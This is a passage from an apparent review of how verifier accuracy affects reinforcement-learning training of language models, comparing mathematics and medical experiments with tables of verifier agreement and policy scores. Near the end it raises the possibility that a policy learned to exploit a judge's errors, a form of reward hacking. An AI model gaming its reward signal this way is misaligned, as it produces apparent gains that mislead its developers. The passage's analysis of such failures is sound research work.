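Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. The contrast between 72.0% and 0.6% supports this, though the two figures come from different tasks. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and several central results come from a single run or one pairing of policy and judge.

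### When better verifiers trained better policies

The experiments above mostly add known errors to a good verifier. Yan and colleagues instead compared real verifiers as the source of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems, and tested it on three other sets. Among the verifiers were four language models, whose VerifyBench scores ranged widely:

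| Verifier | VerifyBench accuracy | Implied $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 0.22 |

The two best verifiers produced clear gains, while the weaker ones gave worse results and could lower the policy's accuracy. Yan and colleagues conclude that VerifyBench is a useful guide for choosing a verifier.

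In a second experiment, verifiers selected correct solutions as training examples for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on solutions selected by gpt-oss-20b improved the model more than training on those selected by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scores 73.1% on VerifyBench.

The harm from weak verifiers doesn't fit the theory of random errors. Because VerifyBench is balanced, accuracy converts directly into $J$, and $J$ is positive for both weak verifiers. Random errors at these rates should only have slowed the policy's learning, but the policy got worse. Either the errors followed patterns that the policy could learn, or the verifiers did worse on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's.

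### When agreement did not rank the good verifiers

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more skeptical conclusion about tasks without a single right answer. They trained Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions, using an AI judge, or verifier, to check each response against a list of weighted criteria. They compared 12 such judges with three expensive reference models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5), which also graded the trained Qwen3 models.

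These are some of the medical results. Agreement is the F1 score against the reference models, and the maximum policy score is 1.

| Verifier | Agreement | Score of the 8B policy | Score of the 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
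| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.33 | 0.29 |

GPT-oss 20B agreed with the reference models more than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8B policy trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the one trained with Grok. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference models to the same degree, but one produced a policy among the best and the other produced a policy far worse than the untrained model. Plesner and colleagues couldn't explain that failure.

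Agreement did identify the weakest verifier, LFM2 24B, which barely helped the 8B policy and ruined the 1.7B one. Across the 11 verifiers other than Qwen3 8B, the published figures give a correlation of 0.58 between agreement and the 8B policy's score. Among the eight of these with agreement of at least 0.70, the correlation is −0.41, but with so few verifiers this is not evidence of a relation in either direction.

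One reason may be that F1 counts every criterion equally, while the reward weights some more heavily. GRPO also uses only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so a judge that is too strict by the same amount on every response would have lower agreement without changing the training updates.

Chance could also explain part of the pattern. Plesner and colleagues didn't repeat their runs under controlled conditions, so nobody knows how much a second run with Grok 4.20 would differ from the first. Grok's published agreement figures are also identical for two different sets of tasks, which suggests one of them might be a mistake. On the harder medical questions, Grok's lead over GPT-oss 20B shrinks from 9 points to 4.

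The title's claim about cheap verifiers has better support. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6. Averaged over all subjects, Gemma achieved 95% of the improvement of the best verifier in each comparison. But Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results. They also never trained a policy with Opus, so it's unclear whether paying more for Opus would have produced a better policy.

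### How far the two experiments conflict

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both showed that very weak verifiers can do harm. Yan and colleagues compared verifiers that differed widely in accuracy, and the two good ones, at 92.0% and 94.8%, both worked well. Their experiment therefore gives little evidence about how to choose between good verifiers, which is where Plesner and colleagues found agreement unhelpful.

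The mathematics and medical results differ on how good a verifier has to be. In mathematics, a verifier with 81% accuracy was apparently too weak. On the medical questions, Mistral 4 Small agreed with the reference models on only 66% of criteria, but an 8B policy trained with it still improved from 0.33 to 0.38. A medical response is scored on many criteria, so some errors may average out, whereas one wrong verdict on a mathematics answer reverses its whole reward. The policies also differed, and the same medical verifier left the 1.7B policy slightly worse than before.

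A minimum accuracy found in one experiment therefore may not hold for another task or policy. Both teams also measured their verifiers on fixed answers, so neither knows how the error rates changed during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own answers at the start and end of each run. Those measurements would show whether Qwen3 8B failed because it was a poor judge from the start or because the policy learned to exploit its errors.
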